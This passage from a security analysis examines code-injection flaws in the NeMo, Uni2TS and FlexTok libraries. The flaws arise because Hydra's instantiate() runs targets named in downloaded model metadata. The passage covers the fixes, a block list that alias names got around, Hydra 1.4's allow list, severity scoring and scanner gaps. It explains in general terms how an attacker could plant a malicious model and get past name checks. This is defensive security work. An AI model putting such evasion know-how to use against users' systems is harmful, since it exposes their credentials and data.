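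NeMo compares the start of each target's name with a list of approved prefixes, which contain the names of packages from NeMo, PyTorch and related libraries. This stops the obvious attacks, because the names of functions in Python's standard library don't normally start with these prefixes. But a target can start with an approved package and still refer to something outside it that the package has imported. Unit 42 concludes that the prefix check alone would not have been enough.

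NeMo therefore also checks the object that the name refers to. It uses Hydra to find the object without calling it, then checks whether the object is a subclass of an expected class and whether its module is on an allow list. A Python class or function normally carries a record of the module that defined it, and that record is the same whichever path leads to the object. In the charting example, the square root function's recorded module would still be math.

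Unit 42 illustrates this with a target that begins with NeMo's name but resolves to a standard-library function for running system commands. The name would pass the prefix check, but NeMo blocks the call because the function's module is not part of NeMo.

The order of the checks probably matters too, because Hydra may have to import a module to find the object, and importing can run code. With the prefix check first, NeMo should import only from packages that Nvidia trusts.

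The fix removes some of the flexibility that Hydra gave NeMo's users. If a researcher writes a new kind of encoder in their own package and names it in a model's settings, NeMo 2.3.2 will presumably not build it. As with Moirai, that flexibility matters little to people who only want to run a finished model.

### Uni2TS 2.0.0

Salesforce also chose an allow list for Uni2TS. Unit 42 describes it as a list of permitted modules with a strict validation check. Existing Moirai models should keep working, since the class names in their config.json files can stay as they are.

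Salesforce fixed the code on July 31, 2025, but people usually install a Python library as a numbered package and receive changes only when the developers publish a new version. OSV's *Salesforce Uni2TS has a Code Injection vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions 1.1.0, 1.1.1 and 1.2.0 as affected and 2.0.0 as the first fixed one. Salesforce does not seem to have published a smaller security update in between. Until 2.0.0 came out, users had a vulnerable copy unless they took the latest code directly from GitHub.

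How long that lasted is uncertain, because neither OSV nor GitLab dates the release of 2.0.0. GitLab published its advisory, which links to the release, on January 10, 2026, and last updated it on January 21. Version 2.0.0 must have been out by then, so the wait could have been anything from no time to nearly six months. The version number may have added to the delay. By convention, developers change the first digit when an update could break existing programs, and careful teams tend to put off such upgrades.

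Some automatic checkers may have detected the flaw even later. The OSV entry, which comes from an advisory database that Python's packaging developers maintain, dates from June 29, 2026. A tool that relied only on that database would have missed the flaw for more than five months after Salesforce's own CVE entry.

### FlexTok

The FlexTok researchers added an allow list of the classes their code may pass to instantiate(). They also switched to parsing the configuration as YAML, a common format for settings files.

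The allow list is what closes the hole, because the flaw never lay in the old parser, literal_eval().

The researchers may have changed the parser because hostile text could make literal_eval() crash the program or exhaust its memory. YAML has a similar weakness, since a short file can refer to the same value repeatedly and become enormous when expanded. Version 2.4 of OmegaConf, the library that holds Hydra's configurations in memory, limits this expansion by default, according to Hydra's *Current breaking changes*.

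FlexTok's list of individual classes is stricter than NeMo's list of packages. This is practical because almost all FlexTok models come from the laboratory that wrote the library, so the list needs to include few outside components.

The researchers also added a warning to their documentation that text in a model file can run as code and that people should load models only from sources they trust. Some users still need this warning even with an allow list in place, because the example on the model card had people call Hydra from their own scripts, and an allow list inside FlexTok may not cover those calls. Anyone who copied that example should check their script as well as update the library. Unit 42 gives no version number for the fix, so users have to check that their copy of the code is newer than June 2025.

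### Hydra's block list

These repairs protected only users of the three libraries. Any other program that passed downloaded settings to instantiate() remained vulnerable, and Hydra's maintainers set out to address the problem in Hydra itself.

By November 4, 2025, they had written a first block list and drafted a warning for Hydra's documentation that a configuration can run arbitrary code. Users could exempt items from the list with an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on. The variable confusingly has the word "allowlist" in its name, but it only makes exceptions to the block list. Everything the block list doesn't mention remains permitted.

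Unit 42 found this block list trivial to evade. Hydra checked whether the text of the target exactly matched a name on the list before working out what the text referred to, so a dangerous function could get through under one of its other names. The maintainers wrote in the documentation that the list was not exhaustive and that developers should not rely on it alone.

Hydra's block list gave some protection. Unit 42 had used the same Python function in all of its test files, and it names that function as an example of what the list refuses, so Hydra would have rejected those files unless Unit 42 had reworked them. A block list like this stops an attacker who copies the simplest published example, but it hardly slows down one who understands Python.

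For months, even this protection existed only in Hydra's source code. Unit 42 noted in January 2026 that no release included it. On June 20, the latest release was still three years old, according to Snyk's *hydra-core vulnerabilities*. Snyk, a security company that rates how well software packages are maintained, added that Hydra could be considered discontinued, although someone had changed its code only two months earlier.

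On August 13, Yadan (2026) announced in *Hydra's next chapter* that Hydra had moved from Meta to an independent organization called Hydra Ecosystem. New releases came out at about the same time, and by August 19, NewReleases, a site that tracks software updates, listed versions 1.3.3, 1.3.4 and 1.3.5.

Hydra 1.3.4 contains the block list, and NVD's August 21 entry for CVE-2026-68508 lists that version as the fix. The entry specifically mentions programs that load models and pass their metadata to instantiate(). It appeared 16 months after Unit 42 notified the makers of the three libraries, who had all changed their code within about four months of being notified.

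Upgrading to Hydra 1.3.4, the version listed as the fix, may not fully protect software that loads models from strangers. Hydra's maintainers write that users of any 1.3 version must still use only configurations they trust, because the block list may not prevent every attack. Four more CVE entries for Hydra appeared on October 6, 2026, two of them for ways around the block list.

The newest 1.3 release is still worth installing, but a program that uses Hydra 1.3 and loads other people's models needs its own allow list, as NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok now have.

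### The allow list in Hydra 1.4

Hydra 1.4 has a built-in allow list, which the maintainers call an execution whitelist. On November 20, 2026, version 1.4 was still a release candidate, a nearly finished version published for testing. A draft from the summer covered only instantiate(), but the release candidate also covers logging, because the settings for Python's logging system can name callables too.

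For a single call to instantiate(), the developer adds one argument:

```python
model = instantiate(cfg.model, _execution_whitelist_="speech_app.models.*")
```

The asterisk stands for everything in the program's own package of models, so Hydra will build any target from that package and refuse others. Hydra rejects an asterisk by itself. It also rejects one for the standard library or Hydra's own code, so the developer has to list each of those targets in full.

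The maintainers advise some care with asterisks even for a program's own packages. Separately installed Python packages can share the beginning of a name, as plugins often do, so an entry meant for one program's models could also admit code from a plugin that the program's developer has never looked at.

Hydra 1.4 checks a target in much the same order as NeMo 2.3.2. According to Hydra's *Target authorization rules*, it compares the name with the list before importing anything, then finds the object and checks its true identity. If the list entry ends in an asterisk, the object must belong to the approved package. If the entry is an exact name, Hydra accepts the object it refers to even when another package defines it, on the assumption that the developer chose it deliberately. When Hydra refuses a target, the error message gives both the name in the configuration and the name of the object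 it found, which should make a disguised target easy to spot.

A configuration can also reach a callable indirectly, for example by naming a harmless lookup function as the target and giving the path of another callable as the argument. Hydra requires the developer to approve both. If an approved function returns a class or another function for later use, the developer must approve that result too. When a configuration asks for a prepared call to run later, Hydra checks the target immediately and makes further checks when the program runs the call.

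Hydra blocks a few callables even if a developer lists them by name. Hydra's *Restricted targets* explains that these could expose or alter Python code already in memory, or change the allow list itself. The maintainers preferred a simple rule to a precise one, so they block one harmless use of a function along with its dangerous uses, which they describe as "intentional collateral damage".

#### Who writes the list

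Hydra programs often contain several layers of code. A researcher's program may call a training framework, which calls instantiate(). The framework's developers know which classes belong to it, but they can't know which classes the researcher has written.

Hydra's *Scopes and application integration* recommends that each layer list only its own classes. The framework approves its built-in models and datasets, and the researcher approves their own package in code that wraps the call to the framework. Hydra then permits both sets. If Nvidia adopted this in NeMo, researchers could add their own encoders without waiting for Nvidia to extend its list.

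The drawback of combining lists is that an overly permissive list from the researcher also applies when the framework builds something from a stranger's settings. Worse, if the researcher has switched off Hydra's checks for the whole program, adding the framework's own list does not switch them back on. This could easily happen when a training recipe that the researcher wrote and trusts loads a pretrained model from the Hub.

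Hydra has an option that makes an inner list replace the outer one instead of adding to it. A library that loads downloaded models should use this option, because otherwise its safety depends on what another developer chose to permit.

A program can use threads to do several things at once. Hydra does not guarantee that an allow list carries over into a thread the program creates, so the developer may have to set the list again there.

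#### From a warning to an error

A program that supplies no allow list still runs in Hydra 1.4, which warns the developer and falls back on the block list. The maintainers plan to remove this fallback in version 1.5, and the same program will then stop with an error.

| Hydra version | Status | Without an allow list | With an allow list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 1.3.4** | Released | Hydra calls any target | Not available |
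| **1.3.4** | Released by August 19, 2026 | Block list | Not available |
| **1.4** | Release candidate on November 20, 2026 | Block list and a warning | Approved targets only |
| **1.5** | Planned | Error | Approved targets only |

The warning stage gives developers time to work out what their programs need. It also leaves people exposed for longer, because the program still loads the model after printing the warning, and many users ignore warnings that don't stop their work.

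Moving to Hydra 1.4 will take some projects a lot of work because of changes unrelated to security. The new version needs Python 3.10 or later, requires matching upgrades to Hydra's own plugins, and removes a number of old features. Some research code will probably stay on 1.3 for years. The maintainers could have made the allow list easier to adopt by also adding it to the 1.3 series, but developers would have had to turn it on, and probably only those who were already careful would have done so.

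NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok will also need changes if they move to Hydra 1.5. Their own checks run outside Hydra, which can't detect them, so their developers will have to give Hydra an allow list or turn Hydra's checks off. An allow list would be safer, because Hydra could then block a target that the library's own check had missed.

### Why the list has to come from the program

Storing the allow list in the configuration, next to the targets, might seem convenient because researchers already keep most of their settings there and each model could declare which classes it needs.

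An allow list stored in a model's settings wouldn't stop an attacker, because anyone who can write a harmful target into the settings can also add it to the list. Hydra's maintainers warn that a configuration containing its own allow list "can authorize its own code". They tell developers to write the list in Python code that they trust, and Hydra's configuration settings can't add to it.

The repairs to the three libraries work for the same reason. Each list is part of the library that the user installs, which an attacker who uploads a model can't change. To defeat the list, the attacker would first have to get hostile code onto the user's computer some other way, such as in a fake Python package, and would then no longer need the model file.

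### What an allow list does not protect against

An allow list limits which callables a configuration can choose, but the configuration still supplies their arguments. The developer therefore has to consider what each approved function could do with the most harmful arguments possible.

With a class like PyTorch's Linear, a hostile configuration could at worst specify a layer so large that the computer runs out of memory. With a function that writes files, however, the configuration might control where they are written. For its own logging, for example, Hydra automatically permits Python's standard component for saving logs to a file, and the maintainers state that the allow list does not restrict where the file goes.

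They advise approving narrow functions. If a program needs to load one of three vocabularies, its developer could write a function that accepts only those three names and add that function to the list instead of one that opens any file. This takes more work than using an asterisk, and it resembles the registry that NeMo already uses for its optimizers.

Developers can also bypass the allow list by accident. Hydra's lower-level functions for looking up a Python object by its path do not check the list, and Hydra's maintainers tell developers never to pass these functions a path from an untrusted configuration. A library that uses one of them to find a class and then calls the class directly would have the original flaw, even on the newest version of Hydra.

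The list does not restrict code that is already running in the same program, because that code could alter or ignore it. The list also does not cover the model's weights. If they are in a pickle file, only the program that opens the file can restrict what the file does.

Finally, Hydra 1.4 and 1.5 both have an option that lets developers disable the allow list and the block list together. Its name includes the word "unsafe", and Hydra's migration guide advises against using it as a routine way to upgrade. It has legitimate uses, such as when a researcher runs experiments from settings that nobody else can edit. But when version 1.5 begins stopping programs with an error, the option will also be the quickest way to get them running again, as turning off PyTorch's restricted loader was for flair's maintainers.

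## How serious the flaws were and who was exposed

Nvidia scored the severity of the NeMo flaw at 7.8 out of 10, while the public record for the Uni2TS flaw shows 9.8, even though the two flaws work in almost the same way and give an attacker the same power. The scores differ because different organizations described the attacker differently. None of them took into account that someone has to load the altered model.

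### The CVSS calculation

Both scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula for severity. It belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports the teams who respond to computer security incidents. An assessor makes eight multiple-choice judgements about a flaw. Three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and four cover how hard the attack is. The last, called scope, is whether the damage can cross into a system with separate security controls. The assessors of both flaws decided that it could not, and in that case the formula is:

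```
impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place (maximum 10)
```

An attacker who can run code can read the victim's files, change them and shut programs down, so all three kinds of damage are rated high, and each high rating has a fixed value of 0.56. The impact score of both flaws is therefore 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³), or 5.87.

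The difference is in exploitability. Complexity is low for both flaws (0.77) because the attack works reliably. MITRE's record shows that Nvidia chose a local attack vector (0.55), low privileges (0.62) and no user interaction (0.85). Multiplying all four values by 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 1.83. Adding the impact score brings the total to 7.71, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8.

The Uni2TS score is based on an attack over a network (0.85) by someone with no privileges (0.85), again with no user interaction (0.85). These values raise exploitability to 3.89 and the total score to 9.76, which rounds to 9.8. FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "High" and higher scores "Critical", so a company that fixes Critical flaws first would patch Uni2TS before NeMo.

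FIRST's working group chose these constants rather than measuring them. It sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then adjusted the formula with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until it roughly reproduced those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point at the boundaries between levels, which is much less than the gap here.

### Who assigned the 9.8

Salesforce submitted its entry without a score. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the 9.8 on January 12, 2026, three days after Salesforce published the entry and one day before Unit 42's report. The entry's change history on CVEfeed, a site that tracks vulnerability records, identifies the assessor only by an ID number, but the same number appears next to CISA's name in MITRE's NeMo record.

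Unit 42 calls both flaws "High", although CISA's score of 9.8 is Critical. Unit 42 may have written its report before CISA added the score, or it may have followed a rating that Salesforce gave elsewhere.

The NeMo flaw also has a score of 9.8, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added on September 23, 2025, about six weeks after Nvidia published its own score of 7.8. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 09/25/2025* (2025), the analyst gave the higher score because the attack could come over a network and they saw no sign that the attacker needed privileges. The two US government assessors therefore gave the flaws the same score, while Nvidia scored the NeMo flaw lower.

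NVD compared its judgements with Nvidia's for 40 vulnerabilities, and the two agreed on 257 of 320. In all six cases where they differed on the attack vector, NVD changed it to "network", citing a lack of information in three of them. In eight cases, Nvidia had scored the attack as needing a user's action, and NVD removed this because its analyst had not identified one. NVD's analysts seem to work from short public descriptions and assume the worst about anything missing, so Nvidia probably raised the scores NVD gave by publishing few details.

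Nvidia may not have looked very closely at each flaw either. The August 2025 bulletins that heise online listed cover eight flaws in six AI products, and Nvidia scored all eight 7.8. CISA made the same choices for Uni2TS as for an unrelated flaw in Salesforce's Marketing Cloud Engagement, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22583*. These answers look a bit like defaults, though different flaws can legitimately get the same score.

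### The person who loads the file

Nvidia's choices fit an attacker who already has an ordinary account on the victim's computer and doesn't need anyone's help. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) uses the same combination for a user who gets an operating system to reveal the administrator's password. The choices behind the 9.8 fit a stranger who can break in over the internet at any time, without anyone at the other end doing anything. Neither set fits an attacker who uploads a model and waits for someone to load it very well.

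Under the guide's rule for malicious files, the attack vector is local if a user downloads a document and opens it in a vulnerable program, however the document arrived. The attacker needs no account on the machine, but the victim has to act, so the correct values for a NeMo file are 0.85 for no privileges required and 0.62 for user interaction required. Nvidia had the two numbers the other way round, but the formula multiplies them, so correcting both mistakes leaves the score at 7.8.

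An assessor could reasonably give the flaws in NeMo and Uni2TS a higher score of 8.8. FIRST treats an attack as coming over the network when the component that receives the malicious data is also the vulnerable one, as with a flaw in a web browser itself. Both libraries can download and load a model with one command, so the assessor could choose "network" and still count the attack as requiring user action.

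| Assessment | Attack vector | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia, for NeMo** | Local (0.55) | Low (0.62) | None (0.85) | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| **NVD for NeMo and CISA for Uni2TS** | Network (0.85) | None (0.85) | None (0.85) | 3.89 | 9.8 |
| **User opens a downloaded file** | Local (0.55) | None (0.85) | Required (0.62) | 1.83 | 7.8 |
| **User's command downloads and loads the model** | Network (0.85) | None (0.85) | Required (0.62) | 2.84 | 8.8 |

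The best defence of the 9.8 is FIRST's advice to score a library for the reasonable worst case, since an assessor can't know how every program will use it. For example, a website might test any speech model whose name a visitor types in. An attacker could enter the name of their own model, and the server would load it without anyone else doing anything. A company with such a service should treat the flaw as a 9.8. But FIRST also asks assessors to explain such assumptions where possible, and neither CISA's entry nor NVD's reasons mention a service like this. For someone loading a model on their own computer, 7.8 or 8.8 is more accurate.

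Makers of products that include a vulnerable library should recalculate the score to reflect how their product uses it. Under FIRST's rule, a product that contains NeMo but never calls the vulnerable code would score 0.

FIRST also warns against judging risk by the basic score alone. It provides adjustments for circumstances that change over time, such as whether a fix exists and how far attack code has developed. If an official fix is available and only proof-of-concept code exists, a score of 7.8 falls to 7.0 and a score of 9.8 falls to 8.8.

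### Other inconsistencies in the records

Nvidia labeled the NeMo flaw as path traversal, but its description in the same record mentions code injection. NVD added the code injection class in September 2025, so searching that database by class finds the flaw. Not all other databases picked up the change. For example, the copy of MITRE's record on the website of Spain's cybersecurity institute shows only path traversal and the 7.8 severity score. Security teams using different databases could therefore see either a High path traversal flaw or a Critical code injection flaw.

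NVD also got the affected versions wrong at first. On September 23 it listed every NeMo version before 24.12 as vulnerable, which would include the fixed version, 2.3.2. It corrected the entry the next day, according to the change history on CVEfeed.

Besides CVSS scores, CISA publishes a short assessment of each flaw to help organizations decide what to fix first. Part of the assessment is whether attackers could automate the attack. CISA answered no for NeMo in August 2025 and yes for Uni2TS in January 2026, and gave no reason for the difference in either record. "No" seems the better answer for both, because an attacker could automate the upload of altered models but would still have to wait for people to load them.

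FlexTok has no severity score because Unit 42 names no CVE entry for it. Hydra later received its own CVE entry, with a score of 7.8.

### What an attack needed

An attack could work only if the victim used a vulnerable version of one of the libraries to load a model with altered settings. The attacker didn't need a password or access to the victim's network.

Altering a model is easy. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker would adapt a popular model, offer some improvement, and change the metadata. The improvement could be real, such as a smaller version of a good speech model for people with modest computers, who would have little reason to suspect it. The attacker could publish the model on the Hub without breaking into Nvidia's or Salesforce's account.

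Getting people to load the model is harder. A new upload from an unknown developer competes with the original and with every other adaptation. An attacker targeting one company could skip the Hub and send the file to an employee, perhaps as a model to evaluate, and might need only that person to load it.

The attacker's code would run with the permissions of the program that loaded the model. On a researcher's laptop, the code could usually read the researcher's documents and any passwords or access keys stored in them. On a company's training server, it might reach private training data and other models. CISA rated the technical impact of both flaws as "total".

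The damage depends a lot on where the program runs. In separate research, Unit 42 used a different method to run its own code through models on two cloud services. On Google's Vertex AI, the code reached a dedicated container that was isolated and had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, it gained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave Unit 42 a way into the customer's Azure environment. A company that loads unfamiliar models in a container with no access keys risks much less than one that loads them on an employee's main computer.

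### Models and downloads

Unit 42 reports that popular models on the Hub that use the three libraries have tens of millions of downloads in total. Its figures for each library are less precise, but they show that the libraries differed widely in popularity.

| Library | Models on the Hub in January 2026 | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| **NeMo** | Over 700, from a variety of developers | No separate figure |
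| **Uni2TS** | Salesforce's models and several adaptations by other users | Hundreds of thousands for Salesforce's models |
| **FlexTok** | Only models from the EPFL laboratory that helped create it | Tens of thousands |

Salesforce's and EPFL's models can account for only a small part of the total downloads, so nearly all must be of NeMo models. Nvidia's Parakeet speech recognition models are among the most popular on the Hub. Still, the 700 NeMo models were only about one in 2,500 of the more than 1.8 million models there in 2025.

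The NeMo flaw was therefore by far the most important of the three. Many developers published NeMo models, so another upload from a stranger would not have stood out. A FlexTok model from an unknown developer would have been the first on the Hub, and FlexTok's few users might well have wondered about it.

The tens of millions of downloads don't show how many computers were vulnerable. The count can be too high, because a company's test server may download the same model every time a programmer changes the code, and one researcher may download it to several machines. It can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of servers. Some people who downloaded these models will have had a repaired version of the library or never loaded the file.

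The download figure is even less reliable as a count of victims. Most of the downloads were probably of genuine Nvidia models, which were safe to load even in a vulnerable version of NeMo because their settings name ordinary NeMo classes. The people at risk were those who loaded models from sources they had no good reason to trust. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many people did this. The download counts do show that an attacker had popular models to imitate and a large audience looking for them.

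Other libraries may have the same weakness. In October 2025, Unit 42 identified over a hundred Python libraries used by models on the Hub, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Unit 42 reports flaws in only three. Using Hydra does not by itself make a library vulnerable, and many may use it only for settings that researchers write themselves, which is what it was designed for.

### Evidence of attacks

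As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws. This is fairly good evidence that there were none on the Hub up to then, because Unit 42 knew what to look for and its parent company sells a scanner that can recognize such models. Attacks were also less likely because hardly anyone outside the companies involved knew how the flaws worked, and attackers already had a familiar method in pickle. But Unit 42 doesn't state how many models it checked, and a search of public models can't find a file that an attacker sent privately.

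There is much less evidence about what happened after Unit 42 published its explanation in January 2026. CISA's assessments list no known exploitation of either flaw, but both were made before Unit 42's report. CISA assessed the NeMo flaw on August 15, 2025, two days after Nvidia published the entry. It added the Uni2TS assessment on January 12, 2026, according to that entry's change history on OpenCVE, another tracking site. MITRE's NeMo record still had the August 2025 assessment in November 2026, which could mean that CISA had heard of no attacks or that nobody had updated the assessment.

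The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a more recent source, but its figures are forecasts. Each day it estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw within the next 30 days. On November 16, 2026, its estimate for the NeMo flaw was 1.2 percent, higher than for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it covers. An earlier estimate for the Uni2TS flaw, on the vulnerability site Exploit Intel, was 0.1 percent. Both probabilities are low, and neither shows whether an attack has already happened.

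An attack of this kind could also go unnoticed. If the code only copied an access key, the victim might discover the theft weeks later and have no reason to connect it with a model. The attacker could delete the repository in the meantime, but the victim's own copy would still contain the altered settings as ordinary text. An investigator who thought to open it could see which function the settings specified for Hydra to call.

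## What scanning on Hugging Face catches, and what users can do

Hugging Face scans files uploaded to the Hub and also shows results from several outside security companies. Most of these scanners look for known malware or pickle code. An altered Hydra target is ordinary text that does harm only when a library acts on it, so it is neither of these. One outside scanner has an alert for such text, but it is unclear whether people browsing the Hub see the alert.

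### What the scanners inspect

Hugging Face runs two checks of its own, one with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV and one for pickle files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle program has to name whatever it imports, so the scanner can extract the names by reading the instructions without running them. Hugging Face sorts known imports into safe and unsafe, but it describes these lists as a best effort and warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

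ClamAV did not detect pickle attacks when Hugging Face wrote that page. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since updated it to look for dangerous code in pickle and PyTorch files on the Hub.

A scanner that searches for known dangerous names has the same weakness as Hydra's block list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) gives an example of a pickle file on the Hub whose dangerous imports no scanner had detected. The firm wrote that all existing scanners rely on lists of bad imports, and it built its own scanner, Fickling, around an allow list instead. Its claim about existing scanners seems too sweeping, because the makers of two outside scanners on the Hub describe methods that go further.

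The first of these, Guardian, is made by the security company Protect AI and has scanned public repositories on the Hub since October 2024. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025, Guardian had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and raised 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Guardian flags any way for a model to run arbitrary code, so not all of these issues were attacks. It flags even code that looks harmless because, Protect AI reasons, attackers can disguise harmful code.

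JFrog, another security company, joined in March 2025, according to SecurityBrief. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that code in a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds and tries to avoid false alarms. A model that gets a warning from Guardian could therefore pass JFrog's check. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine formats that its commercial product, Xray, can scan for malicious code. Neither safetensors nor .nemo is among them, though the scanner on the Hub may cover different formats.

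In October 2025, Hugging Face added results from VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. xcid and bquintero (2025), in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, announced that VirusTotal would continuously scan more than 2.2 million public repositories. In the method they describe, the Hub computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database without sending the file itself. If an attacker changes one word in a model's settings, the file gets a new hash, and the database will have no result for it until somebody submits that exact file.

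### What a user sees on a model's page

The Hub shows scan results next to the files in a repository. For pickle files, it also lists the imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Guardian alerts link to a longer report in Protect AI's public database, and VirusTotal results also link to a public report (VirusTotal, 2025). If a scanner flags even one file as unsafe, the Hub shows a warning for the whole repository.

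According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed. An "ok" badge means only that the scanner found nothing it recognized as unsafe.

The warning doesn't remove the file. Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to delete it, which is little help if the owner is the attacker. Protect AI offers automatic blocking, but only to Guardian customers. Anyone who loads a model by name in Python may never open the web page where the warning appears.

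Hugging Face's documentation shows little change in scanning during 2026. An earlier version of *Malware Scanning* stated that a scan started whenever somebody saved a change or visited the repository's page. The current version mentions only saved changes. If that is accurate, a model uploaded before a scanner could detect an attack might keep its old result, although the outside companies that run scanners may rescan files on their own schedules. The documentation has separate pages for malware, pickle files, leaked passwords, Protect AI and JFrog, but none for model settings.

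### Unit 42's criticism of the Hub

In January 2026, Unit 42 complained that Hugging Face did not make the metadata in these files easy to see, although it does this for pickle imports, and did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe.

The first complaint is fair for NeMo, because its settings are inside the .nemo archive, which a user normally has to download and open to read them. It is wrong, or at least overstated, for Uni2TS, because config.json is an ordinary text file that anyone can open on the Hub.

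FlexTok is somewhere in between, because its settings can also be inside the safetensors file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to read them without downloading the weights. The first eight bytes of the file give the length of a header, which contains the metadata and a description of the weights. A short Python script can fetch just the header. Hugging Face uses the same method to display details of a model's weights on the Hub. A programmer could therefore check a FlexTok file in seconds, but most users wouldn't think to write a script.

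Hugging Face could probably make this easier by extracting the targets from a model's settings and listing them next to the file, as it does with pickle imports.

#### Protect AI's alert for Hydra targets

The second complaint is harder to judge, because Protect AI has an alert for this kind of attack. According to Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, for the alert to apply, the model must store its metadata as YAML or JSON, the metadata must contain Hydra targets, and the targets must contain potentially malicious code that runs when the model loads. Protect AI names NeMo and FlexTok as examples.

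The third condition matters most, because ordinary NeMo models contain Hydra targets too. Protect AI doesn't explain how Guardian identifies malicious targets. A list of dangerous functions would have the same gaps as Hydra's block list, while an allow list could wrongly flag researchers' own classes.

Protect AI probably added the alert between April and November 2025. Its April 2025 update listed four new kinds of detection, none for Hydra. A search index held a copy of the alert page in November, two months before Unit 42 published its findings. Protect AI could have added the alert before the flaws were public, as it had done for a flaw in Keras, another machine learning library.

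Guardian's Hydra alert probably appears on the Hub. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI, Guardian catches pickle, Keras and other exploits described in Protect AI's knowledge base, which includes the Hydra alert. The alert's page also directs users to the database that Guardian's warnings on the Hub link to, but that page doesn't mention the Hub or show an example from it. The most direct test would be to upload a harmless model with an unexpected target and see whether a warning appears.

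Unit 42 may have meant only that the Hub treats pickle, but not these two formats, as inherently risky. That could be true even if Guardian warns about individual files. A warning on every safetensors file would do more harm than good, because people would soon ignore it. But a reader of Unit 42's report could easily conclude that no scanner on the Hub checked for these attacks, and that was probably wrong by January 2026.

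### Palo Alto Networks' commercial interest

When Unit 42 criticized the Hub's scanning, its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, owned Protect AI, which helped to provide that scanning. Unit 42's report didn't mention the connection. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its agreement to buy Protect AI on April 28, 2025, the same month it notified the makers of the three libraries. It completed the purchase on July 22, according to a later Palo Alto Networks (2025) announcement.

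Palo Alto Networks hosts a second version of the alert page, *Understanding Model Threats*. The text is nearly the same, but it calls the code "potentially suspicious" instead of "potentially malicious" and advertises Prisma AIRS instead of Guardian. Neither version is dated.

Unit 42 also credits Prisma AIRS with discovering the flaws. A company that sells a scanner benefits if readers believe that safe-looking files are dangerous and that the Hub's free checks miss the danger. This is a reason to separate the claims that outsiders can check from those they can't, though it doesn't make the findings false.

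Sources other than Palo Alto Networks support the central claims. Nvidia and Salesforce published CVE entries for their libraries, and all three development teams changed their code. Hydra's code and documentation are public, so any programmer can confirm that instantiate() accepts ordinary functions. Hydra's maintainers have also acknowledged the danger in a security advisory.

Outsiders can't easily check the claims about Prisma AIRS because Unit 42 hasn't published enough to show how the product found the flaws, how often it misses an altered model or how many false alarms it raises. Outsiders also have to take Unit 42's word that it found no malicious models. That statement is more believable than most because a real attack would have been better advertising for the company.

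### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes NeMo, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the Hub. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), announced the $12.93 billion deal on September 3 in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. He wrote that the Hub had more than 3 million models and that Nvidia was its largest contributor, with over 500.

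Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, supported the sale. He wrote that open-source AI was at "an inflection point", in a post quoted in *NVIDIA plans to acquire Hugging Face and keep AI development platform open* (Demaitre, 2026). DW reported that he also told CNBC he aimed to keep running an independent and neutral platform within Nvidia.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by late October 2026. Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027, according to a regulatory filing cited by Fortune (2026). On October 28, Stan (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition, including whether Nvidia could use the Hub to hurt rivals.

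If the deal goes through, Nvidia will control both NeMo and the site where many people get NeMo models. It could then have the Hub display the settings inside .nemo files without another company's cooperation. But it would also decide how prominently the Hub warns people about Nvidia's own format. Huang wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety, but he made no specific promise about scanning. Nvidia repaired NeMo within a few months of Unit 42's notice, so there is no particular reason to expect it to hide such flaws. However, its public description of the flaw was poor, and users would be better off if Hugging Face kept showing results from scanners that Nvidia doesn't control.

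### What users can do

No single measure covers every way a model could run hostile code. The four below work at different points, so they are most useful together.

| Measure | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Repaired library version** | The attacks Unit 42 described | Flaws nobody has reported; unsafe calls in a user's own script |
| **Fixed revision from a known publisher** | Changes made after the user checked the model | Hostile settings already in that revision |
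| **Scanning** | Known malware and familiar pickle attacks | New or disguised attacks; files the scanner never received |
| **Isolation without credentials** | Theft of keys and files kept outside the environment | The code running; misuse of data inside the environment |

Updating is the first step because it takes little effort and fixes the known vulnerabilities. Users need at least NeMo 2.3.2, Uni2TS 2.0.0 or a copy of FlexTok's code from after its June 2025 fix. Old projects are worth checking as well as the main installation, since a project often has its own copy of a library and can keep a vulnerable version for years.

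#### Choosing a publisher and a revision

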